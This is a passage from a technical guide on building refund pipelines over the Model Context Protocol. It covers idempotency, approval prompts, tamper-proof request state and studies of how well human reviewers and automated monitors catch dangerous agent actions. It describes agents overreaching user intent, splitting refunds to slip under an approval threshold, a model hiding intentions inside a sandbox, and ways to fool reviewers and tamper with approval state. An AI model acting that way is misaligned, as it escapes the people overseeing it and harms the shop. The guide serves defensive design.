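4. The connection breaks, and the host sends the call again with a new `id` but the same `request_key`.
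5. Machine C finds the key and returns the saved result without making a payment.

This follows the pattern in the IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft from the body that sets many internet standards. Under the draft, a server that receives a repeated request should return the first result, whether success or error. The server can also keep a fingerprint of the original request to detect changes. If the same key arrives with a different amount, the payment server should refuse the call, because either the key or the amount is wrong.

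In step 2, the database must let only one machine record a given key, or two copies of the call that arrive together could both lead to a payment. If B fails after paying but before saving the result, C will find a refund marked as started. C must then check with the card processor whether the refund went through before paying again.

The code between the model's decision and the actual call should create the idempotency key, not the model. tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026) recommends this because that code handles every attempt and works the same way each time. Calculating the key from the arguments is also risky. Prerit Munjal said in a talk at the MCP Dev Summit in India that a model often rephrases its arguments when it retries. If the refund tool had a free-text field for the reason, new wording would produce a new key and a second payment.

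A key based on the case avoids this, but the shop has to define what counts as one refund. If a customer is owed 30 euros for a broken shade and later 30 euros for a broken base, the two refunds need different keys. The payment company also has to keep the keys long enough. If it deletes them after 24 hours and the shop's application restarts after a weekend and repeats its unfinished calls, the customer may get the money twice.

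The US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP", and that developers may implement it badly or overlook it. The July version of the protocol did not change that, and it makes the problem more pressing because clients can no longer recover a lost reply. A tool definition can include `idempotentHint`, which tells clients that repeated calls are harmless, but as Munjal noted, the protocol never checks whether the hint is true.

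Tasks alone don't solve the problem, because the reply containing the task's identifier can also get lost. Google's sample code for a slow refund creates a new random task identifier on every call and then starts the payment. Unless the payment function checks for duplicates, a repeated call would start a second refund.

### Moving an existing server

Most servers probably need little work. Alexander's proposal includes a survey in which a language model sorted 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers by how they used session identifiers.

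| Use of the session identifier | Share | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| None in the server's own code | 90.0% | None |
| Standard set-up code for the kit | 6.3% | Delete it or update the kit |
| Storing application data | 2.5% | Switch to handles or to the caller's account |
| Routing in a proxy or gateway | 0.7% | Design a replacement |
| Login and permission checks | 0.5% | Use another identifier and review the security |

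The survey counted a hobby project and a busy commercial server equally, so the share of traffic that depends on sessions could be higher than these figures suggest. "None" refers only to removing sessions. A server that used sampling, mid-call questions to the user or the early version of tasks needs other changes, and updating the kit may not be enough to switch on the new version.

Old and new clients will coexist for some time. *MCP went stateless*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, advises operators to log the protocol version of every request, announce an end date for the old version, and keep sticky routing and the session store until no traffic uses the old version. Deleting them on the day of the upgrade will cut off clients that still depend on sessions.

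A client that supports both versions can try the new format first and fall back to `initialize` if the server is old. If the server returns status code 400, the client has to read the error in the body to tell which version it is dealing with, because new servers also use that code for several errors. Manufact, a company that hosts MCP servers, rebuilt its open-source framework, mcp-use, for the new version. Its technical chief, Toniato (2026), warns in *The age of stateless MCP* that clients should not treat a failed login or a timeout as a sign of an old server either.

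Toniato also recommends testing failures by sending consecutive requests to different machines, breaking a connection mid-reply, and sending headers that contradict the body. For the payment server, the most useful extra test would be to cut the connection just after a refund, repeat the call and count the payments.

### Measured gains and endorsements

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) compared gateways with and without sessions. In the gateway with sessions, finding the right session and routing the request took 3.45 milliseconds on average, 75% of the response time. At the same load, that gateway used 85.3% of its processor capacity, while the one without sessions used 27.2%. Users would not notice the delay because the model itself takes seconds to respond, but removing sessions could let an operator handle the same traffic with far fewer machines, perhaps a third as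 many if processor use grows in proportion to traffic. The figures cover only the gateway, not the tools behind it.

In an older test from August 2025, Stacklok's *MCP server performance* reported 290 to 300 requests a second when clients shared ten sessions, but only 30 to 36 when every request opened a new one. ChatGPT resembled the slow case because it opened a session for each call. Stacklok, which sells software for running MCP servers, ran the test on a local test cluster with a tool that only repeats its input. The difference would be smaller on real servers if their tools take longer to run.

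Figures published since the July release are weaker evidence about the protocol. Toniato measured 10,982 operations a second with the new mcp-use and 8,615 with the old, a gain of 27%, and server start time fell from 151.6 to 68.1 milliseconds. But these tests ran on one machine and compared two versions of a framework that Manufact had completely rewritten. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Toniato attributes the smaller, faster package to the kit's separation of client and server code, not to the removal of sessions.

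The other companies in that announcement, including Microsoft, Cloudflare and Netlify, praise the design but give no performance measurements. Many of them sell hosting or tools for MCP. Supabase, a database company, says its server already ran without sessions, so it gains little in scale, but it can now ask users to confirm an action, which was difficult before. Other servers may also gain little in scale, since nearly all the official kits already had a stateless mode.

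Direct savings on equipment can be small. AWS puts the price of a basic two-machine session store at about $23 a month and expects more benefit from having less to maintain. *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (Willison, 2026) offers some evidence that the new version is simple to use. Willison, an independent developer, had drifted away from MCP but built three projects with the new version in the week of its release.

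Traffic has grown quickly, though the new stateless design is not the only reason. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August reached 98 times their January level, after more than doubling in a month. OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find at the time. The foundation acknowledges that usage figures do not show where calls fail.

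## Choosing where a person must approve, and pausing for the answer

The tools page of the Model Context Protocol says that a person "SHOULD" be able to refuse tool calls. It also recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, and display a call's inputs before sending them. Displaying the inputs lets a person notice, for example, that a customer's letter is about to go to the payment company.

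All of this is advice to the host. The specification overview of the Model Context Protocol says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the same page makes such words binding only when they are in capitals. The overview also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, and a `tools/call` message looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

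Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 pause some actions until a person approves. The survey relied on public documentation, so it shows which products offer approval prompts but not how many users switch them off.

### Hints about what a tool does

A host can use a tool's annotations to decide whether to ask a person for approval. These are optional fields in the tool definition that describe the tool's behaviour, and four of them are yes-or-no hints.

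| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if missing | What a host might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true | Check the results for untrusted text |

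If a hint is missing, the host should assume the more dangerous value. In hosts that use the hints, leaving out `readOnlyHint` on a simple query tool therefore causes needless approval prompts, as Salesforce's *General Best Practices* warns.

The hints don't fit the refund pipeline well. A refund adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so the payment company could truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false. The same is true of a tool that sends email. A host that asks for approval only before destructive calls would let both run. The hints also describe the tool rather than each call, so they are the same for a refund of 5 euros and one of 5,000.

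A server can also give false hints. When contributors discussed the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a hint it can't trust. According to a blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026), the project compromised by requiring clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and letting each client decide which servers to trust. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

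A host can use hints from an untrusted server to add an approval prompt, but never to skip one. Wrongly labeling a tool as destructive wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but if a tool is wrongly labeled as read-only and the host skips the prompt, it can delete files without anyone's approval. For untrusted servers, the host needs its own list of tools that may run without asking. The shop can rely on `readOnlyHint` from its own order server because its developers can check the code.

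### Host, gateway or server

The shop can check for approval in the host before a call goes out, in a gateway on the way, or in the server while it handles the call.

| | Host | Gateway | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The conversation, the arguments and results from all servers | Calls from every application that uses it, but not the conversations | Its own records, such as earlier refunds, and the caller's login |
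| How an action can avoid the check | Another application calls the server directly | The agent uses a route that bypasses the gateway | The host answers the server's question without showing it to anyone |
| A likely configuration mistake | Permanent approval for a tool that does many things, such as `execute_tool` | A rule that names specific tools and misses a new one | A limit on each refund but not on their total |

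The host is the best place to judge whether an action fits the customer's request, because only the host has the whole conversation. But Wang and colleagues rank checks in the application as the easiest to bypass. A bug can defeat them, and so can prompt injection, where the model wrongly treats text in an email or tool result as an instruction.

A gateway can apply one rule to all of a company's agents. It can block `refund_card_payment` using the `Mcp-Name` header alone, and it can read the amount if the tool's definition marks `amount_cents` for copying into a header. Finer rules also depend on who is calling and which record the call affects, as Caldeira (2026) explains in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*. The gateway can also send approval questions to the clients itself.

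An approval check in the payment server covers every application that calls it, but the server depends on the host to show its question to a person. A function in the client returns the answer, and the example function in the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript documentation is a placeholder for a real user interface. A carelessly written host could accept every question automatically or let the model fill in the form, and the server could not detect this.

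The payment company can get stronger evidence by sending the staff member to its own website. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* calls this URL mode. The host shows the web address and asks for permission to open it. The staff member logs in on the payment company's page and approves the refund there, so the answer never passes through the host. The server still has to check that the person who logged in is allowed to approve this refund. Servers must also use URL mode to collect passwords and card details.

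Each rule works best in the component that has the facts needed to apply it. The shop's host can check that the carrier reported the parcel lost, and the payment server can check how much it has already refunded.

### Confirming a refund, step by step

Suppose the payment company lets each shop set an amount above which refunds need confirmation, and the shop has chosen 50 euros. In older versions of MCP, a server that needed a person's answer during a call typically held the connection open until the person replied.

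The current version uses a multi round-trip request. The server ends the call with a question, and the client later sends the call again with the answer. The examples here leave out the `_meta` block that every request must contain. The agent starts by calling `refund_card_payment` for 8,400 cents, in a request with the `id` 40. The server sees that 84 euros is over the limit and responds:

```json
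{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 40,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_refund": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Refund 84.00 EUR for payment pay_7731? Earlier refunds: none.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "approve": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Approve this refund" }
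            },
            "required": ["approve"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "cGF5Xzc3MzE6ODQwMA.5b1e9c"
  }
}
```

The question is an elicitation, and its `requestedSchema` describes the form the host should display. `requestState` is text that the client must return unchanged. The server may send this question only if the client listed `elicitation` among its capabilities. Otherwise, the server should refuse the refund rather than pay it without confirmation.

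Developers should take the format from the final specification. The Model Context Protocol's May 2026 release-candidate announcement used `inputRequired` as the result type and described the question with `"type": "elicitation"`, so code copied from it will not work with the final version.

The host now shows the form to a member of staff. It has to make clear that the payment server is asking and offer ways to decline or cancel. The original request is over, so the person can take a minute or ten without keeping a connection open. When she ticks the box and submits the form, the client sends the call again with a new `id`, the original arguments, her answer and the `requestState`:

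```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_card_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "payment_id": "pay_7731",
      "amount_cents": 8400,
      "request_key": "refund-A-1042-lost-parcel"
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_refund": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "approve": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "cGF5Xzc3MzE6ODQwMA.5b1e9c"
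  }
}
```

The server checks the answer, makes the payment and returns an ordinary result with `resultType` set to `complete`.

The `action` field can also be `decline`, if the person refused, or `cancel`, if she closed the form without choosing. `accept` means only that she submitted the form. If the box was unticked, the client sends `accept` with `"approve": false`, so the server has to check both fields. The form should not set `approve` to true by default, because the specification advises hosts to fill in default values. After a refusal, the server should include in its result that a person refused, or the model may handle the refusal as a fault and try again.

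The server can answer the second call with another question. The protocol sets no limit on the number of rounds, so the client and server should each set one. A response can also contain `requestState` without any questions, for example when the server is overloaded and the client needs to retry later. The client can then repeat the call without asking anyone.

Servers may ask questions only while they are handling a client's request. Model Context Protocol's *SEP-2260* (2026), the proposal that made this a requirement, argues that users will then understand why a question appears and clients can judge what the answer is for. It reports that a GitHub search found only one program that broke the rule, a contrived example by one of the proposal's authors. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the staff member expects the question, because the agent may have started the call without their knowledge.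 The host should therefore show which customer's case the question belongs to.

### Protecting the saved state

The server can write whatever it needs to continue into `requestState`, so any of the payment company's machines can finish the refund. But `requestState` passes through the client, which the payment company doesn't control, so Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat it as input from an attacker.

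*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives an example of how a client could bypass human approval. A server's saved state records that a request to delete three files is at step 1, waiting for confirmation. A malicious client changes the state to step 2 and substitutes a different file, which the server then deletes even though no one has approved the deletion. Encoding the state in base64, a common way of representing data as plain text, doesn't prevent this because anyone can decode it, change it and encode it again.

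The usual protection is an HMAC, a code that the server calculates from the text and a secret key:

tag = HMAC(secret key, state)

The server puts the state and the tag in `requestState`. When the text comes back, the server recalculates the tag and rejects the call if the two tags differ. A client without the key can't produce the right tag for altered text. The payment company's machines all need the same key. If the state is confidential, the server can use authenticated encryption, which also hides the contents.

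A valid tag shows only that the server once wrote this state. The specification therefore recommends including three more facts in the protected text.

| Fact in the state | What the server can then reject |
|---|---|
| The account that made the call | Another shop's attempt to use the state |
| The tool's name and a fingerprint of the arguments | A confirmation of 84 euros attached to a refund of 840 euros |
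| An expiry time | An answer that arrives long after the question |

The same state could still arrive twice before it expires. In this case the `request_key` prevents a second payment.

The right expiry time depends on how long people take to answer. Caldeira's demonstration gives an operator five minutes to confirm a risky database change. A shop whose manager approves refunds between other tasks might need an hour. During that hour a colleague could refund the customer by another route, so the server should check the payment again before issuing the refund. If approvals usually take hours or days, the Tasks extension suits them better.

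The tag does not protect the person's answer, which the client adds separately in `inputResponses`. A malicious client can receive the question and write `"approve": true` without asking the person. To rule this out, the payment company has to collect the answer on its own website.

### What to ask, how often and with what information

Wang and colleagues break approval down into several design choices, including what a person approves, what triggers the prompt, how long the approval lasts and what information the person sees.

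Most products request approval for individual commands or calls. This can produce dozens of prompts for one programming task, and people tend to click through that many. The most common remedy is an "always allow" button, but each click permanently widens what the agent can do. If an employee clicks it for a refund of 12 euros and the host stores only the tool's name, the host will later send a refund of 5,000 euros without requesting approval. The host should store limits with the permission, such as refunds of up to 50 euros until the end of the shift.

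Another remedy is to ask for approval only when an action leaves a sandbox. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this reduced approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. This works for code that runs on an isolated machine, but the shop cannot issue a real refund inside a sandbox.

Asking for approval according to risk suits the shop better. Wang and colleagues cite RTBAS, a research system that asks only about risky actions. In its tests, it stopped all targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. None of the 21 products had adopted it, although OpenAI's Codex similarly asks only when an action crosses the sandbox boundary. The shop doesn't need such a complex system, because the amount of a refund is already a good measure of what a mistake would cost.

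Some products also let the person edit an action before approving it. If a staff member changes the refund from 84 euros to 42, the arguments no longer match the fingerprint in `requestState`. The host has to drop the pending call and start a new one for 42 euros.

The approval prompt should give the person enough information to decide. Wang and colleagues found that many products show only the raw command, and some just ask whether to allow the action. Fewer show more detail, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change. The shop's staff would learn very little from the raw arguments `pay_7731` and `8400`. They need the customer's name, the order, the amount in euros, the carrier's report and any earlier refunds.

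The host should take these facts from the servers' records, not from the model's summary. If the model has confused two orders, its summary may describe a reasonable refund for the wrong customer. The payment server's message can't supply the missing facts because the payment company doesn't know what happened to the parcel, so the host has to show the carrier's report and the customer's letter next to the question.

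### A policy for the refund pipeline

The shop could combine these choices in a policy like this one. The amounts are only examples.

| Action | When a person must approve | Where the check happens | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading orders and payments | Never, if the record belongs to the customer whose case is open | The host | Nothing at the time; the host logs the call |
| Drafting replies | Never for drafts; before sending anything other than a standard reply | The host, with separate tools for drafting and sending | The recipient, the full text and the customer's letter |
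| Refunds up to 50 euros | Only if the carrier has not confirmed the loss, or automatic refunds have reached 4,000 euros that day | The host | A daily list of automatic refunds, or the full case if a check fails |
| Refunds over 50 euros | Every time | The payment server, through elicitation | The amount, order, carrier's report and earlier refunds |
| Changed tool definitions | Before an agent can use the new version | The host or gateway, by comparing the definition with a saved copy | The old and new versions side by side |

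Suppose the shop handles 200 refunds a day, and each takes six tool calls. If every call needed approval, staff would see 1,200 prompts, which would take five hours at 15 seconds each. If 40 of the refunds exceed 50 euros and 30 customers need a non-standard reply, the policy produces 70 prompts on a day when all other checks pass. Staff could spend a minute on each and finish in 70 minutes.

The daily limit matters because 160 refunds of up to 50 euros go out each day without approval. A faulty agent could pay the maximum on every one, a total of 8,000 euros, or more if it also made extra refunds. The limit stops automatic refunds at 4,000 euros a day. If ordinary small refunds average 20 euros, they total 3,200 euros a day, so the limit seldom interrupts normal work.

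An agent can also get around the 50-euro threshold, even without bad intent, by splitting a refund. If the model reads in the server's error message that refunds over 50 euros need approval, it may try two refunds of 42 euros instead. The payment server should therefore apply the threshold to the total refunded for each payment, including the refund it is about to make.

The rule for changed definitions addresses a gap that the NSA describes. Servers that users already trust can often change what they do without new approval, and users may not notice. When a definition changes, the host should also cancel any "always allow" permission for that tool, because the person gave it for the old version. Comparing definitions won't catch a change in the server's code that leaves the definition the same, so the shop still needs limits on what the payment login can do.

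### Approving a plan or each call

When the van fire destroys 20 parcels, the shop may have to approve 20 refunds. Asking about each one lets staff look at every case, but they may stop reading after the first few. Staff could instead approve one plan that covers all the refunds. Wang and colleagues note that plans are easier to understand but hide the details of individual actions. The coding agent Devin uses both kinds of check, asking people to approve its plan at the start and to review the resulting code changes at the end.

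A plan is useful as a control only if code can compare the agent's later calls with it. "Refund the customers affected by the fire" is too vague, because the agent would decide who was affected and how much each customer gets. A list of 20 payment identifiers with amounts is precise enough. The shop should let the agent look up all the orders without asking, then request approval once the list is ready and before the first refund.

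MCP has no special message for approving a plan. If the host handles the approval itself, the payment server doesn't know about it and will still ask about every refund over 50 euros. The payment company could solve this with a tool that accepts a list of refunds and asks one question about all of them. Elicitation forms can't contain tables, but they can offer a list of options from which the person selects several. Shortened to two refunds, the form's schema could look like this:

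```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "approved": {
      "type": "array",
      "title": "Select the refunds to pay",
      "items": {
        "anyOf": [
          { "const": "pay_7802", "title": "Order A-1101: desk lamp, 84.00 EUR" },
          { "const": "pay_7809", "title": "Order A-1107: two bowls, 31.50 EUR" }
        ]
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["approved"]
}
```

The staff member selects the refunds she agrees with, and the server pays only those. If she remembers that one customer has already received a replacement, she can leave that refund out without rejecting the others. The form should start with nothing selected, so she has to look at the list before submitting it.

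New facts may also turn up after she has approved the list. The host can let the agent drop a refund without asking again, because the shop can still pay it the next day. The agent needs a new approval to add a customer or raise an amount.

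## Testing whether human approval catches dangerous actions

The shop's approval policy produces about 70 prompts a day. These prompts protect the shop only if its staff refuse actions that shouldn't go ahead, such as a refund to the wrong customer. A team needs four measurements to find out whether staff do this.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Dangerous actions the reviewer stopped, divided by all dangerous actions the reviewer saw |
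| False-block rate | Safe actions the reviewer stopped, divided by all safe actions the reviewer saw |
| Time | Seconds per prompt, plus any time spent writing rules beforehand |
| Change over a session | The catch rate among early prompts compared with the rate among late ones |

Tests should report the catch rate and the false-block rate together, because a reviewer can catch every dangerous action by refusing everything, or avoid blocking any safe action by approving everything.

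### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate doesn't show that they approve without reading, because if 10 of 1,000 prompts were for dangerous actions, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A reviewer who approved 970 of those prompts could have refused all 10 dangerous actions or none of them, so the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

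OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approved an even higher share of real requests, 99.1%, but denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions (*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The difference gives some support to this interpretation, but people also reject safe plans because they prefer a different approach.

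The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produce a prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched permission checks off at some point or turned off Claude Code's prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

To calculate a catch rate, somebody has to know which actions were dangerous. The simplest way is to plant some.

### Anthropic's comparison of people and an automated reviewer

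In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether human approval catches dangerous actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a separate model allows or blocks the agent's actions.

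The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. People usually call this decline approval fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, though, so the figures compare people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

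The company was assessing its own product, and it used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers' own code was not at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The comparison also does not include false-block rates for the same sessions. All the planted actions were coding commands, and some of these, such as deleting a directory, are easier to recognize as dangerous than a refund to the wrong customer, which looks like any other refund. The result is strong evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in a stream of prompts, but it does not measure how often the shop's staff, or people supervising MCP pipelines in general, would catch dangerous actions.

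Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### How automated review works, and what it misses

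Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking. Fixed rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. Edits inside the project directory are also allowed, because developers can undo them. A classifier model decides whether to allow or block everything else, including calls to external tools.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model evaluates that action again, reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of safe actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

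The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In the refund pipeline, a staff member might ask the agent to "sort out the van fire", and a similar classifier might take that as permission for refunds she never intended.

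The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence its decision, and hostile text in a tool's result cannot reach it. But the same design would work poorly for refunds, because the classifier would see a call to refund 8,400 cents for `pay_7731` but not the order server's result saying that the carrier had lost the parcel. The shop would have to supply that fact to the classifier from its own records.

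OpenAI's automated reviewer checks only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. In an example from the company's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Trębacz and colleagues warn that human and automated testers misled the reviewer, and that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

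*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found that automated review misses many more dangerous actions when requests are deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic itself says auto mode should not replace careful human review of critical infrastructure.

### What the catch rates mean for 500 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, 5 of them dangerous. The expected number that gets through is:

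dangerous actions × (1 − catch rate)

At the testers' average catch rate of 13.6%, about 4.3 of the 5 dangerous actions would get through (5 × (1 − 0.136)). At auto mode's rate of 89%, about 0.55 would get through (5 × (1 − 0.89)). If one person reviewed all 500 prompts in a single session, most of the dangerous actions would come after the fiftieth prompt. At a catch rate of 5%, about 4.75 would get through.

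Auto mode misses an average of 0.55 dangerous actions per batch of five. If its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all five is 0.89⁵, or 56%, so at least one gets through in 44% of such batches. The shop can accept that if the worst outcome is a wrong refund of 84 euros, but not if it is publishing every customer's address.

Multiplying the two reviews' miss rates underestimates how many dangerous actions got past both. The testers missed 86.4% of the 1,053 actions and auto mode missed 11%, which would leave about 100 (9.5%) missed by both, but the actual number was 110. Multiplying is only accurate if people do equally well on the commands auto mode misses and on those it catches. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (14.6%). Some commands were probably hard for both.

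Adding a human to auto mode would therefore have lowered the expected number of misses among five dangerous actions from 0.55 to 0.52. This estimate assumes people would behave the same way in a combined system. They might read more carefully if they saw fewer prompts, or less carefully if they knew a model had already checked the actions.

The gain also depends on whether a person can overrule the automated reviewer. The figure of 0.52 applies if either reviewer can block an action. If a person can overrule every block, a dangerous action is stopped only when both object, which happened for 137 of the 1,053 commands (13%). About 4.3 of the 5 dangerous actions would then get through, the same as without the automated reviewer. A clear warning that gives the reason for the block might make people more careful, but a team should test that before relying on it. Claude Code returns to manual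 approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so people take over when the agent has already attempted several suspicious actions.

### How many prompts a person can handle

If attention runs out, asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. Turan labelled 125 actions of coding agents as safe, in need of approval or forbidden, choosing mostly hard cases. A language model scored the risk of each action, and the system sent every action above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The probability that this reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on the number of earlier reviews, ℓ:

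r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews. After that the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20% at review 65 and stays there.

With this capacity, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw every action. The miss rates are high partly because the risk scores were poor on such difficult cases.

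An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions if the system sent 88% of them to the reviewer. If the system sent only 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

These results follow from the formula, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to real people. A fresh reviewer in the model catches everything, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early in a session. The simulation gives good reason to measure fatigue, but its best share of 64% is not a target to copy.

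Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. One labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and another only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human reviewers may agree more or less than that, but a catch rate means little until a team has settled which actions count as dangerous.

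Practitioners describe similar fatigue in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Statement about permission prompts | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
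| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Others admitted that they stopped reading under deadline pressure. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect tiredness or haste.

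The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. The answers are also self-reported, and someone can read a prompt carefully and still miss the danger. A survey can therefore explain why reviewers fail, but it can't measure how often they catch dangerous actions.

### Letting users write the rules beforehand

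Another way to reduce prompts is to have people decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

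One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions automatically and passed the other 10 to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Model filters first | Own rules |
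|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their difference from the group with the model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

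The rules protected so little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked every unrequested reading of it without affecting the assigned tasks, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

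In the group with the model, stopping unrequested actions depended heavily on the participants' final decisions. The model passed all 7 of these actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

The day was simulated, and nobody risked their own money. Some of the unrequested actions were mild, and participants might have wanted them. For example, in all three groups, more than 80% of those asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. The four categories were broad, and narrower rules, such as a spending limit, might have worked better. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

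Yan separately built a proxy that applies such rules to MCP tools. A language model reads each tool's definition and assigns the tool to one or more categories. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. The shop has only a few tools, so it would do better to categorize them by hand.

### Showing what an action will lead to

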